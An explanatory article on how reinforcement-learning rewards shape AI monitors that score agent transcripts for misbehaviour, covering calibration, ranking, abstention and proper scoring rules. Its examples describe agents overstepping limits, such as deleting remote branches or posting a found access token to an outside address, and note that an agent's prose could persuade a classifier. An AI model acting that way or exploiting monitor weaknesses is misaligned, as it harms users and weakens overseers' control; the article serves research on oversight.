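# Rewarding AI Monitors for Calibrated Suspicion Scores and for Abstaining

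## What does a monitor report, and how does a reward shape it?

An AI monitor is a language model that reads the record of another AI agent's work and judges whether the agent misbehaved. The record, or transcript, contains the agent's messages, its tool calls (shell commands, file edits, web requests) and their results. Monitors developed from guard models, the classifiers that filter chat. According to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), guards such as Llama Guard and WildGuard read one prompt or one response, and only recent guards judge an agent's whole run, where harm can come from the combination of a request, a tool's output and an action.

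Developers can train a monitor by reinforcement learning. The monitor judges transcripts whose correct labels are already known and receives a reward that depends on its judgment. The simplest reward is one point for a right answer. Other rewards score the accuracy of a probability or penalize misses and false alarms differently, and some allow the monitor to pass a case to a human. Researchers have not settled which of these rewards to use for monitors. Most of the relevant experiments are on question answering and content moderation, so applying their results to monitors is an inference.

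### What goes in and what comes out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor in daily use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a classifier that checks each potentially risky action before it runs. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it could read everything. It missed the fewest when it read only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

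In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor with four billion parameters that reads the user's request, the list of available tools, and every action and result so far. The monitor can judge a finished run, or a single action before the agent carries it out.

A monitor's simplest output is a verdict of misbehaviour or benign. A suspicion score, the monitor's stated probability from 0 to 1 that the transcript contains misbehaviour, holds more information, because you can turn it into a verdict by picking a cut-off but can't recover it from the verdict. *RePolicy* (2026) compared many guards on agent transcripts and had to reduce all their outputs to safe or unsafe. For one guard, a "yes" probability of 0.5 or more counted as unsafe, so cases at 0.51 and 0.99 got the same label. Another guard had a third label, "Controversial", which also counted as unsafe.

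A monitor can produce a score without writing it down. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that masks parts of a text, measures how well it can reconstruct them if it assumes the text is safe and then if it assumes the text is unsafe, and converts the difference into a probability. But reinforcement learning usually grades what a model writes, so the score that matters most here is a number in the monitor's answer.

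A monitor can also abstain, meaning it declines to decide. Abstention becomes escalation when the case goes to a human or a stronger model at a known cost. Anthropic's classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter, then a slower second stage reviews whatever was flagged, using written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. Misses on real overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%, though that figure is rough because the test included only 52 such actions. A fixed rule hands over to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the classifier itself never decides to escalate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence that starts with probes on a model's internal activity, then moves through a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent to automated investigation and human response.

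### One training step

Zheng and colleagues know each transcript's label, safe or unsafe, because a generator wrote the transcripts to specification. It built each unsafe transcript around a planned unsafe action and wrote safe versions with the same opening.

The monitor reads each transcript and writes several judgments of it, say eight. Sampling is random, so the judgments differ in their reasoning and sometimes in their conclusion. A program checks each judgment against the transcript's label and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the label is misbehaviour and five of the eight judgments are right. The average reward is then 0.625, so the right judgments are 0.375 above it and the wrong ones 0.625 below. Training adjusts the monitor's weights to make above-average judgments more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a stronger adjustment the further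 a judgment's reward is from the average.

This is the core of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and *COPO* (2025) describes it in similar terms. GRPO also divides the differences by their standard deviation within the group, a step called group standardisation. If all eight judgments earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the monitor learns nothing from the transcript. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) treats this loss of signal as a main weakness of the method.

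At no point does anyone show the monitor the right number. If one sampled judgment ends in 0.4 and another in 0.7, the training step only makes one of them likelier than before, along with whatever reasoning led up to it. Everything therefore hangs on how the reward grades them. Write s for the suspicion score and y for the label, 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for benign:

| Reward | What a judgment earns |
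|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 1 if the verdict matches y, otherwise 0 |
| Log-loss | ln s if y = 1; ln(1 − s) if y = 0 |
| Brier | −(s − y)² |
| Thresholded | 0 if s falls on the right side of a fixed cut-off; minus one cost for a miss, minus another for a false alarm |

Log-loss and Brier are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that stating the true probability earns the monitor a higher expected reward than stating any other number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) writes the same rules with the sign reversed, as losses to minimize.

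The StepGuard reward is close to binary correctness. It gives half a point for the right label and another half for also naming the right kind of risk. Before reinforcement learning, the monitor was right on 69.3% of safe cases and 91.1% of unsafe ones. Plain GRPO moved those figures to 75.3% and 88.3%. A variant that gives larger updates to whichever class the monitor currently judges less accurately moved them to 78.4% and 86.4%. So the weight on each kind of error shifts a trained monitor's verdicts. StepGuard doesn't output a suspicion score, so these results don't show how training changed its probabilities.

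### Ranking well and being calibrated

Calibration is one of two ways a monitor's scores can be good, and the two are easily confused. It is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 30% of the transcripts that score 0.3 should turn out to be misbehaviour. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard calculation, which sorts the predictions into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

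AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a random misbehaving transcript scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a value of 1 as perfect separation and 0.5 as guessing when AUROC is applied to agents' runs.

Here are ten invented scores, for seven benign transcripts and three misbehaving ones:

| Bin | Scores | Misbehaving | Average score | Observed frequency | Gap |
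|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 | 0 of 3 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 3 of 3 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.06 |

Every misbehaving transcript scores above every benign one, so AUROC is 1. The ECE is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.51, so the scores are badly calibrated. The monitor flags all ten transcripts at a cut-off of 0.5. It makes no mistakes at 0.85, but nobody could know to choose that cut-off without labelled cases.

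If the seven low scores are changed to 0.05 and the three high ones to 0.95, the ranking is still perfect and the ECE drops to 0.05. A monitor that gives all ten transcripts a score of 0.3 has an ECE of zero, even though it cannot tell them apart.

Both failures appear in real measurements. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that judge their own progress at physical tasks. All eight overestimated their accuracy, but their confidence generally ranked right judgments above wrong ones better than chance. A simple rescaling that preserved the order of the confidence scores cut the ECE substantially without improving discrimination. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), models that predict whether a security guardrail got a case right also had high AUROC, but their ECE was 0.206 at best. In one of the question-answering comparisons by Damani and colleagues, a confidence taken from the probabilities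 of the answer's words had the best AUROC of seven methods, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36.

A milder form of the constant-0.3 problem appears in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). Training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while the true success rate was 0.057 per step. Much of the fall in ECE came from learning that success was rare. AUROC also rose by 0.048 to 0.101, depending on the reward, which is better evidence that the agent had learned to tell cases apart.

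A team that reads the fifty most suspicious transcripts each day needs only the monitor's ranking. Calibrated probabilities are needed when a team weighs the effort of a review against the harm of a miss. Rescaling the scores can provide these probabilities afterwards, if somebody has labelled transcripts similar to those the monitor will score.

Much of this evidence concerns confidence, the probability that a model's own answer is right, which is not quite the same as a suspicion score. A monitor that gives a suspicion score of 0.05 is 95% confident in the verdict "benign". If a monitor gives 0.95 to nine in ten misbehaving transcripts and one in ten benign ones, and 0.05 to the rest, its scores distinguish misbehaving transcripts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.90. But its confidence is 95% in every verdict, so its confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC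 of 0.5. A result about one kind of AUROC may therefore not hold for the other.

### Why a fixed label still leaves a probability

The label is 1 if the agent misbehaved and 0 if it did not, but a monitor can report a score in between because it may be uncertain which label is correct. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that a model's answer, once written, is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it.

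A monitor may not have enough information to tell whether an agent misbehaved. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the local ones. In another case, the user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it. Because Anthropic removes tool results, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. Two transcripts like that can look identical to the monitor but have opposite labels. The monitor has no grounds for scoring them differently, so the best score for both is the share of such transcripts that are misbehaviour.

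An invented example will serve from here on. A monitor meets three kinds of transcript and can tell the kinds apart, but cannot tell transcripts of the same kind from one another:

- A routine edit: the agent changes a file the user named and runs the tests. 2% are misbehaviour.
- An unexplained deletion: the agent deletes a file partway through its task, and nothing visible accounts for it. 30% are misbehaviour. The rest are harmless tidying.
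- A token upload: the agent finds an access token nobody gave it and posts it to an outside address. 95% are misbehaviour.

Suppose the monitor scores a hundred actions of each kind. The best possible scores are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.95, which give an ECE of zero. The AUROC is about 0.92, and no reward can raise it, because the 30 guilty deletions look exactly like the 70 innocent ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor gets 37 of the 300 actions wrong, including 30 guilty deletions that it lets through.

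Suppose the monitor escalates every deletion instead. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself, falls to two thirds. Its selective risk, the error rate on that share, is 7 in 200, or 3.5%, which doesn't include the work of reviewing the hundred escalated cases. Evaluators face the same trade-off. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) leaves out runs where the judge model could not reach a verdict and had found no violation, and it tracks coverage alongside the violation rate. A low violation rate on its own could just mean that the judge skipped the hard cases.

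The 30% figure depends on the evidence this monitor has about each deletion, and more evidence would change it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives information about whether a repository holds uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and about whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Suppose 40 of the hundred deletions hit uncommitted work, and 28 of those were misbehaviour, compared with 2 of the other 60. A monitor with this information could replace the single score of 0.30 with 0.70 for the first group and about 0.03 for the second. Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful because it separates the deletions that are likely to be misbehaviour from those that are not.

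Training data can also make a kind of action look like stronger evidence of misbehaviour than it is. If deletions appeared only in transcripts of misbehaviour, deletion would be a superficial cue, a feature that correlates with the label in training but isn't evidence of misbehaviour. Zheng and colleagues guard against this by adding benign transcripts that involve the same tools as the unsafe ones.

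During training, the monitor receives individual deletions labelled 1 or 0, never the 30% figure itself. A label of 1 makes judgments that lean towards misbehaviour more likely, and a label of 0 makes them less likely. Out of a hundred deletions, thirty push the monitor's answer up and seventy push it down. Where the answer settles depends on the size of each push, which the reward sets.

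## What does a right-or-wrong reward teach a monitor?

Under a right-or-wrong reward, the "benign" and "misbehaviour" labels push the monitor equally hard in opposite directions, so the seventy harmless deletions always outweigh the thirty that were misbehaviour. For example, a monitor might judge one deletion eight times, answering "misbehaviour" three times and "benign" five times. If the label is misbehaviour, the average reward is 0.375 and each "misbehaviour" judgment earns 0.625 more than that. If the label is benign, the average is 0.625 and each "misbehaviour" judgment earns 0.625 less than that. Group standardisation divides by the same number in both cases, so one label's update is the exact reverse of the other's. Over a hundred deletions, the monitor therefore drifts towards "benign" wherever it started.

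### Why 0.3 earns nothing extra

Let p be the probability of misbehaviour given everything the monitor can see. The verdict "misbehaviour" earns p on average and the verdict "benign" earns 1 − p. A monitor that answers "misbehaviour" in a share q of its judgments therefore earns

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

This is a straight line in q, so the best q is 0 if p is below one half and 1 if it is above. For the deletions, always answering "benign" earns 0.70. A monitor that answered "misbehaviour" 30% of the time, to match the true probability, would earn only 0.58.

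GRPO's standardisation doesn't preserve the 30% figure. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that several algorithms with a binary reward all maximize some increasing function of the probability of a right answer. For REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, the function is the probability itself. For GRPO it is close to the arcsine of the square root of that probability, and for fine-tuning on the model's own right answers it is close to the logarithm. They argue that, with a flexible enough model, these functions all have the same optimum, which puts all the probability on right answers.

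Their argument assumes that each question has a fixed set of right answers. The deletions break that assumption because transcripts that look identical carry different labels, so the choice of function does matter here. With the logarithm, the upward push on q is proportional to 1/q and the downward push to 1/(1 − q). Thirty upward pushes balance seventy downward ones when 30/q = 70/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.30. With GRPO's function, the same factor multiplies both pushes, so the seventy downward pushes always outweigh the thirty upward ones and q goes to 0. Ordinary supervised training maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the right label, so in principle it can teach the monitor the 30% figure from the same labels with which GRPO trains it to always answer "benign".

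The suspicion score a monitor writes in its answer is separate from its probability of outputting each verdict. If the reward checks only the verdict, then "benign, 0.02", "benign, 0.30" and "benign, 0.49" all get the same reward. Deriving the verdict from the score with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't help, since every score below 0.5 still gets the same reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general case, in which the expected reward is the same for every way of spreading probability over the outputs that count as right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that any optimum puts all its probability on a single output, but their proof only shows that a single right output is one of the optima. Any mixture of right outputs earns just as much, so the reward pushes the verdict to an extreme but does not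 constrain the written score.

The written score can still drift during training, because GRPO gives every token of an output (each word or piece of a word) the same credit. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) notes that this includes tokens that had nothing to do with the result. If a monitor tends to write 0.02 next to "benign", training will reinforce the 0.02 whenever "benign" is right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects a model trained on a 1-or-0 reward to be overconfident. This follows from the algebra for the verdict's probability, but for a written score it is a guess about the model's existing habits.

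Rewards like this are common in work close to monitoring. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trains a guard model with GRPO and gives it 1 point if a judge model accepts its output as correct. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a judge of agents' runs, with 0.3 of the reward for a correct overall verdict and 0.7 for labelling the individual steps correctly. Neither reward uses a stated probability.

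### Unequal penalties only move the cut-off

A developer who worries more about misses can penalize them more. Suppose the penalty is M for a miss and F for a false alarm, and the probability of misbehaviour is p. The average penalty is then pM for the verdict "benign" and (1 − p)F for "misbehaviour", so the monitor does best to flag a transcript when p is above F/(F + M). *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this formula and credits the reasoning to Charles Elkan. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the example of a large credit-card payment, which a bank may sensibly refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

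*SA-DRL* (2026), on ransomware detection, uses a penalty of 2.0 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. With those penalties alone, the cut-off would be 0.2, and a monitor would flag all the deletions. But the detector also earns a reward for correct classifications, which lowers the effective ratio of miss to false-alarm penalties to about two to one. The cut-off is then about one third, so the monitor would pass the 30% deletions as benign.

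Changing the mix of training transcripts can also move the cut-off. Elkan's theorem on rebalancing implies that keeping only one in four benign transcripts has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2. This would reduce the seventy harmless deletions to about eighteen, making the thirty harmful ones the majority.

None of this trains the score, because with a cut-off of 0.2, scores of 0.21 and 0.99 still earn the same reward. Elkan shows that for decisions between two classes, any table of costs reduces to a single number, the cut-off. Elkan advises leaving the training data as they are, estimating probabilities, and applying the costs afterwards. That advice was for the Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, but the reasoning seems to carry over to monitors. If a monitor estimates probabilities, a team whose review capacity doubles could change the cut-off the same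 day, whereas a monitor trained for one cost ratio would need retraining.

### What happened in content moderation

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested a right-or-wrong reward on moderation, a task fairly close to monitoring in which the model reads a message and answers "Safe" or "Unsafe". They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, separately on this task and on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each training set had only 500 examples.

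One version of each model learned through supervised learning to give the right label straight away, with no reasoning. Another version reasoned first and learned through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right final label and 0 otherwise. In both versions, "confidence" means the probability the model assigns to its decision token, the "Safe" or "Unsafe" it finally outputs, and not a number it was asked to write down.

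The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent, so an ECE of 12.2 is 0.122 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Training used part of the OpenAI Moderation dataset and none of XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution. The last row for each dataset gives results for a fix that Yaldiz and colleagues propose.

| Test set and training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation: untrained | 82.2 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 24.3 | 81.8 / 17.3 |
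| OpenAI Moderation: supervised | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation: GRPO | 87.8 / 12.2 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation: GRPO with repair | 88.6 / 8.7 | 89.6 / 7.1 | 88.5 / 7.1 |
| XSTest: untrained | 74.9 / 23.0 | 80.9 / 18.2 | 83.6 / 15.5 |
| XSTest: supervised | 76.0 / 11.9 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| XSTest: GRPO | 79.8 / 20.2 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 86.2 / 13.5 |
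| XSTest: GRPO with repair | 80.0 / 15.5 | 87.6 / 8.9 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

Plain GRPO usually produced a more accurate model than supervised training did, but always a worse calibrated one. The smallest model's ECE equaled its error rate, at 12.2% on the moderation cases and 20.2% on XSTest. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would show the same match, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would be its error rate. The 4B model's figures match almost as closely. GRPO did lower the ECE compared with the untrained model, but mostly by reducing mistakes, which is also how Yaldiz and colleagues interpret the result.

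The commonsense results are similar. On the dataset it had trained on, the smallest model was more accurate with GRPO than with supervised training (73.7% versus 68.6%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 24.4 versus 7.4).

Rescaling the scores afterwards can fix some of this miscalibration. Fitting an order-preserving curve to labelled moderation cases lowered the GRPO models' ECE on that dataset to between 4.1 and 4.9, about the level of supervised training. On XSTest, the same method left the two smaller models at 12.8 and 11.0 but lowered the largest to 1.6.

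Ranking is harder to recover. On the moderation test, the smallest GRPO model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.72 before training and 0.78 after supervised training. The two larger GRPO models improved on their untrained versions, reaching 0.79 and 0.77, but stayed below the supervised models. These figures describe confidence in the model's own answer, so they don't show how well the models ranked unsafe messages above safe ones.

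### Was it the reward or the reasoning?

The untrained models were already overconfident, so the right-or-wrong reward can't have caused the overconfidence here. Yaldiz and colleagues ran two tests to find out why the reward didn't correct it.

In one test, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per example from the untrained models and counted how often the decision token had a probability above 0.99. On the moderation task, this was 99.8% of outputs for the smallest model, 94.6% for the 4B model and 97.2% for the 8B model. Reinforcement learning makes some sampled outputs more likely than others, so having hardly any moderately confident outputs would hamper any reward that only reweights samples. A right-or-wrong reward also wouldn't favour a moderately confident output if one appeared. They add that if a model started out calibrated, with a probability of 0.7 on the right label, each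 reward would push that probability higher.

In the other test, Yaldiz and colleagues took cases where the model had answered, for example, "Safe" with near-certainty, and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different case that had ended in "Unsafe". The verdict flipped in 100% of the moderation cases for the smallest model, 92.4% for the 4B model and 96.9% for the 8B model, and the new verdict was again nearly certain. The new reasoning was about a different message, so a model that weighed the evidence again should have become less sure. They conclude that the decision token only extracts the reasoning's conclusion. A monitor whose reasoning ended in "harmless tidying" would then put about 99% on "benign", however weak the argument was.

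Only the GRPO models in the table reasoned, so part of the gap in calibration between them and the supervised models may come from the reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of safety classifier with and without reasoning, after fine-tuning it on example reasoning and labels, with no right-or-wrong reward. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the wrong ones. With false alarms limited to 1% of safe texts, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) likewise found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, while a guard that only output labels had an ECE of 4.3%.

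The reward does seem to increase overconfidence when a model's confidence has room to rise. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even as accuracy improved. They measured confidence as the probability of the generated text, so applying the result to a monitor's verdict is an inference.

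The moderation results may not carry over to agent monitors, because the messages are much shorter than agents' transcripts and the largest model had eight billion parameters. Yaldiz and colleagues also used the test set to pick each model's best checkpoint, which inflates the trained models' results.

### A repair, and its bias

If the decision token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning before it, training has to act on that token directly. Yaldiz and colleagues keep GRPO for the reasoning but replace it on the decision token with a cross-entropy loss, which pulls the token's probabilities towards a target. The target is 100% on the chosen label if the decision was right, and 50% "Safe" and 50% "Unsafe" if it was wrong. They chose an even split for wrong decisions because pulling the token towards the right label might make it contradict the reasoning.

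In moderation, the repair cut ECE by 3.5 to 3.9 points on the dataset the models had trained on, with little change in accuracy. On the commonsense questions, it cut the smallest model's ECE by 8.4 points, but the 4B model lost 2.7 points of accuracy. Giving the added loss five times the weight cut the smallest model's ECE on those questions from 16.0 to 4.3, but raised it from 5.3 to 9.6 on a commonsense dataset the model hadn't trained on.

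The even split also biases the monitor's confidence, because it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the monitor's reasoning always concludes that a deletion is benign. The target for "benign" is 1 in the 70% of cases where that is right and 0.5 in the other 30%. The loss is lowest at the average target, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The monitor would end up 85% confident in a verdict that is right 70% of the time, so its suspicion score would be 0.15 when it should be 0.30.

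With two options, a model that is right with probability a should settle at a confidence of (1 + a)/2. Even perfect training would therefore leave its confidence above its accuracy by half the error rate. The published numbers fit this prediction, since ECE lies between half the error rate and the full error rate in all six moderation results with the repair. The 4B model, for example, was wrong on 10.4% of the OpenAI Moderation cases and had an ECE of 7.1.

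Always using the true label as the target would give 0.70 for the deletions. "Benign" would still be the more likely word, so the verdict would still match the reasoning. With two options, the contradiction that Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to avoid arises only in cases where the reasoning is wrong more often than right.

### Decision tokens and written scores

A monitor that writes "suspicion: 0.3" in its answer gives a different kind of number from the probability of its decision token. Chegini and colleagues compared the two in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, by asking it for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. Again allowing false alarms on 1% of safe texts, they measured the share of unsafe texts it caught:

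| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the decision token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning made the token's probability a worse score and the written number a better one, so the two perform similarly for a model that reasons. Chegini and colleagues attribute the weakness of written scores to their coarseness. If a model writes only a few different numbers, there may be no cut-off that gives a false-alarm rate near 1%. On several datasets, the written scores caught nothing.

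Those written numbers came from a prompt, with no training on the score itself. When Damani and colleagues asked a model trained with a binary reward to write its confidence, the written scores had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer did much better. The fix from Yaldiz and colleagues would not improve a written score, because it acts only on the decision token. The reward has to depend on the written number in order to train it.

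## How do log-loss, Brier and thresholded rewards differ?

Log-loss, Brier and thresholded rewards all depend on the suspicion score a monitor writes, but they penalise the same mistake by different amounts. They are easier to compare as losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. As before, s is the suspicion score and p is the probability of misbehaviour given everything the monitor can see.

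### Why the true probability is the best score

The Brier loss is (1 − s)² if the transcript turns out to be misbehaviour and s² if it turns out to be benign. The first happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on s. The squared term is zero when s = p and positive otherwise. So p is the only best score, which makes the rule strictly proper.

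Log-loss is −ln s for misbehaviour and −ln(1 − s) for a benign transcript. The expected loss is −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s), and its slope as s changes is

−p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (s − p) / (s(1 − s)).

The slope is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above p, so the loss is lowest only at s = p. Log-loss is therefore strictly proper too.

Other plausible losses fail this test. If the loss is the absolute difference between the score and the label, its expected value is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. This is a straight line in s, so the best score is always 0 or 1. For the deletions, where p is 0.30, the honest score of 0.30 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a score of 0 has an expected loss of 0.30. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that the square is the only power of the absolute difference that gives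 a proper rule.

The table shows the expected loss for one deletion. The last column uses a thresholded loss with a cut-off of 0.2, where a miss has a loss of 0.8 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.2.

| Score written | Brier | Log-loss | Thresholded at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
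| 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.14 |

Even the honest score leaves a loss of 0.21 or 0.61, which only better evidence could lower.

Under both Brier and log-loss, a monitor's best score is the true probability of misbehaviour, but the two rules penalise errors differently. Brier adds the square of the gap between the score and that probability, wherever the gap lies. Log-loss penalises the same gap more near 0 and 1. Suppose a monitor writes 0.07 for the routine edits, of which 2% are misbehaviour. The error adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier loss and 0.026 to its expected log-loss. If it writes 0.55 for transcripts that are misbehaviour half the time, the error again adds 0.0025 to Brier loss but only 0.005 to log-loss. Most of a monitor's transcripts are benign, so this difference affects most of its training.

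### Scores of 0 and 100

A monitor that writes whole percentages will sometimes write 0 or 100. If it writes 0 for a transcript that contains misbehaviour, the log-loss is infinite. GRPO compares each judgment's reward with the group's average, which is then infinite too, so the training step has no usable baseline for the other judgments.

Developers usually limit log-loss by clipping scores, which means treating every score below a small number ε as ε and every score above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. The largest possible loss is then 4.6 with ε = 0.01, or 6.9 with ε = 0.001. But clipping also makes the reward flat below ε and above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, a monitor gets the same reward for scores of 0, 0.002 and 0.01, so it has no incentive to distinguish a transcript with a 1 in 500 chance of misbehaviour from one with a 1 in 100 chance.

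*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) mentions two existing criticisms of the log score, that it is unbounded and that it reacts strongly to small changes in the probabilities. Brier avoids both and needs no clipping, but it gives a model very little reason to separate "rarely" from "never". In one of the paper's examples, a model should put nine tenths of its probability on one label and spread the remaining tenth evenly over all 100 labels. If it puts everything on the one label instead, its expected Brier score drops only from 0.812 to 0.802, while its expected log score drops to minus infinity. A monitor faces a smaller version of the same problem. If a transcript has a 1% chance of misbehaviour, writing 0 instead of 0.01 adds just 0.0001 to the monitor's expected Brier loss.

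### A thresholded reward is proper but flat

If the penalty is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, the F/(F + M) formula gives a cut-off of t, so the monitor does best to flag a transcript exactly when p is above t.

The true probability is therefore always on the side of the cut-off with the lower expected loss, so no other score can do better. This makes the rule proper, but not strictly proper, because every other score on the same side does equally well. In the table, scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90 all give the same loss, 0.14.

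Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, simulated how a flat stretch in the reward affects training. They took a Brier reward for a model's confidence in its answers and held it constant below 0.75, the cut-off at which the model would answer. With a moderate pull towards the starting model, the learned confidence settled at 0.7499, at the edge of the flat stretch. The resulting decisions were never better than those from the full Brier reward, and were sometimes worse. The clipped rule was still proper, so properness alone doesn't guarantee a gradient to train on.

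### Averaging over cut-offs

Log-loss, Brier and thresholded rewards differ in how they weight the same set of losses. Suppose many teams use the same monitor, and each raises an alarm when the score is above its own cut-off t. Each team loses t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. The total loss is the sum of these losses, with the team at cut-off t given weight w(t), and each of the three rewards corresponds to a different choice of w(t).

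If the transcript is misbehaviour, the teams that miss it are those with cut-offs above s. Their total loss is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from s to 1. If the transcript is benign, the teams with cut-offs below s raise a false alarm, and their total loss is the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to s. Two choices of weight give familiar results:

| Weight w(t) | Loss if misbehaviour | Loss if benign | Result |
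|---|---|---|---|
| 2 everywhere | (1 − s)² | s² | Brier |
| 1/(t(1 − t)) | −ln s | −ln(1 − s) | Log-loss |

For log-loss, the factor 1 − t cancels in the first integral and leaves 1/t, whose integral from s to 1 is −ln s. The second integral works the same way. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives a short version of the Brier calculation and leaves log-loss as an exercise.

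The average also shows why the monitor does best by reporting honestly. A wrong score misleads teams whose cut-offs lie between it and the true probability, and it helps no team. Suppose the monitor writes 0.10 for a deletion when the true probability is 0.30. Teams with cut-offs between 0.10 and 0.30 then stay silent when they should raise an alarm, and each of these teams loses 0.30 − t on average, where t is its cut-off. With a weight of 2, these losses add up to 0.04, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.21 in the Brier column above.

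A scoring rule is strictly proper if it puts some weight on every interval of cut-offs, however short. Buja and colleagues prove this, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives a nearly identical condition. A thresholded reward puts all its weight on one cut-off, so a wrong score doesn't change the decision if it falls on the same side of that cut-off as the correct score.

The result is much older than language models. Buja and colleagues trace it to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and by Savage in 1971. They credit the most general form to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), which used weather forecasts as an example. Conversely, essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of thresholded losses, so a developer who picks a proper reward implicitly picks how much weight each threshold gets.

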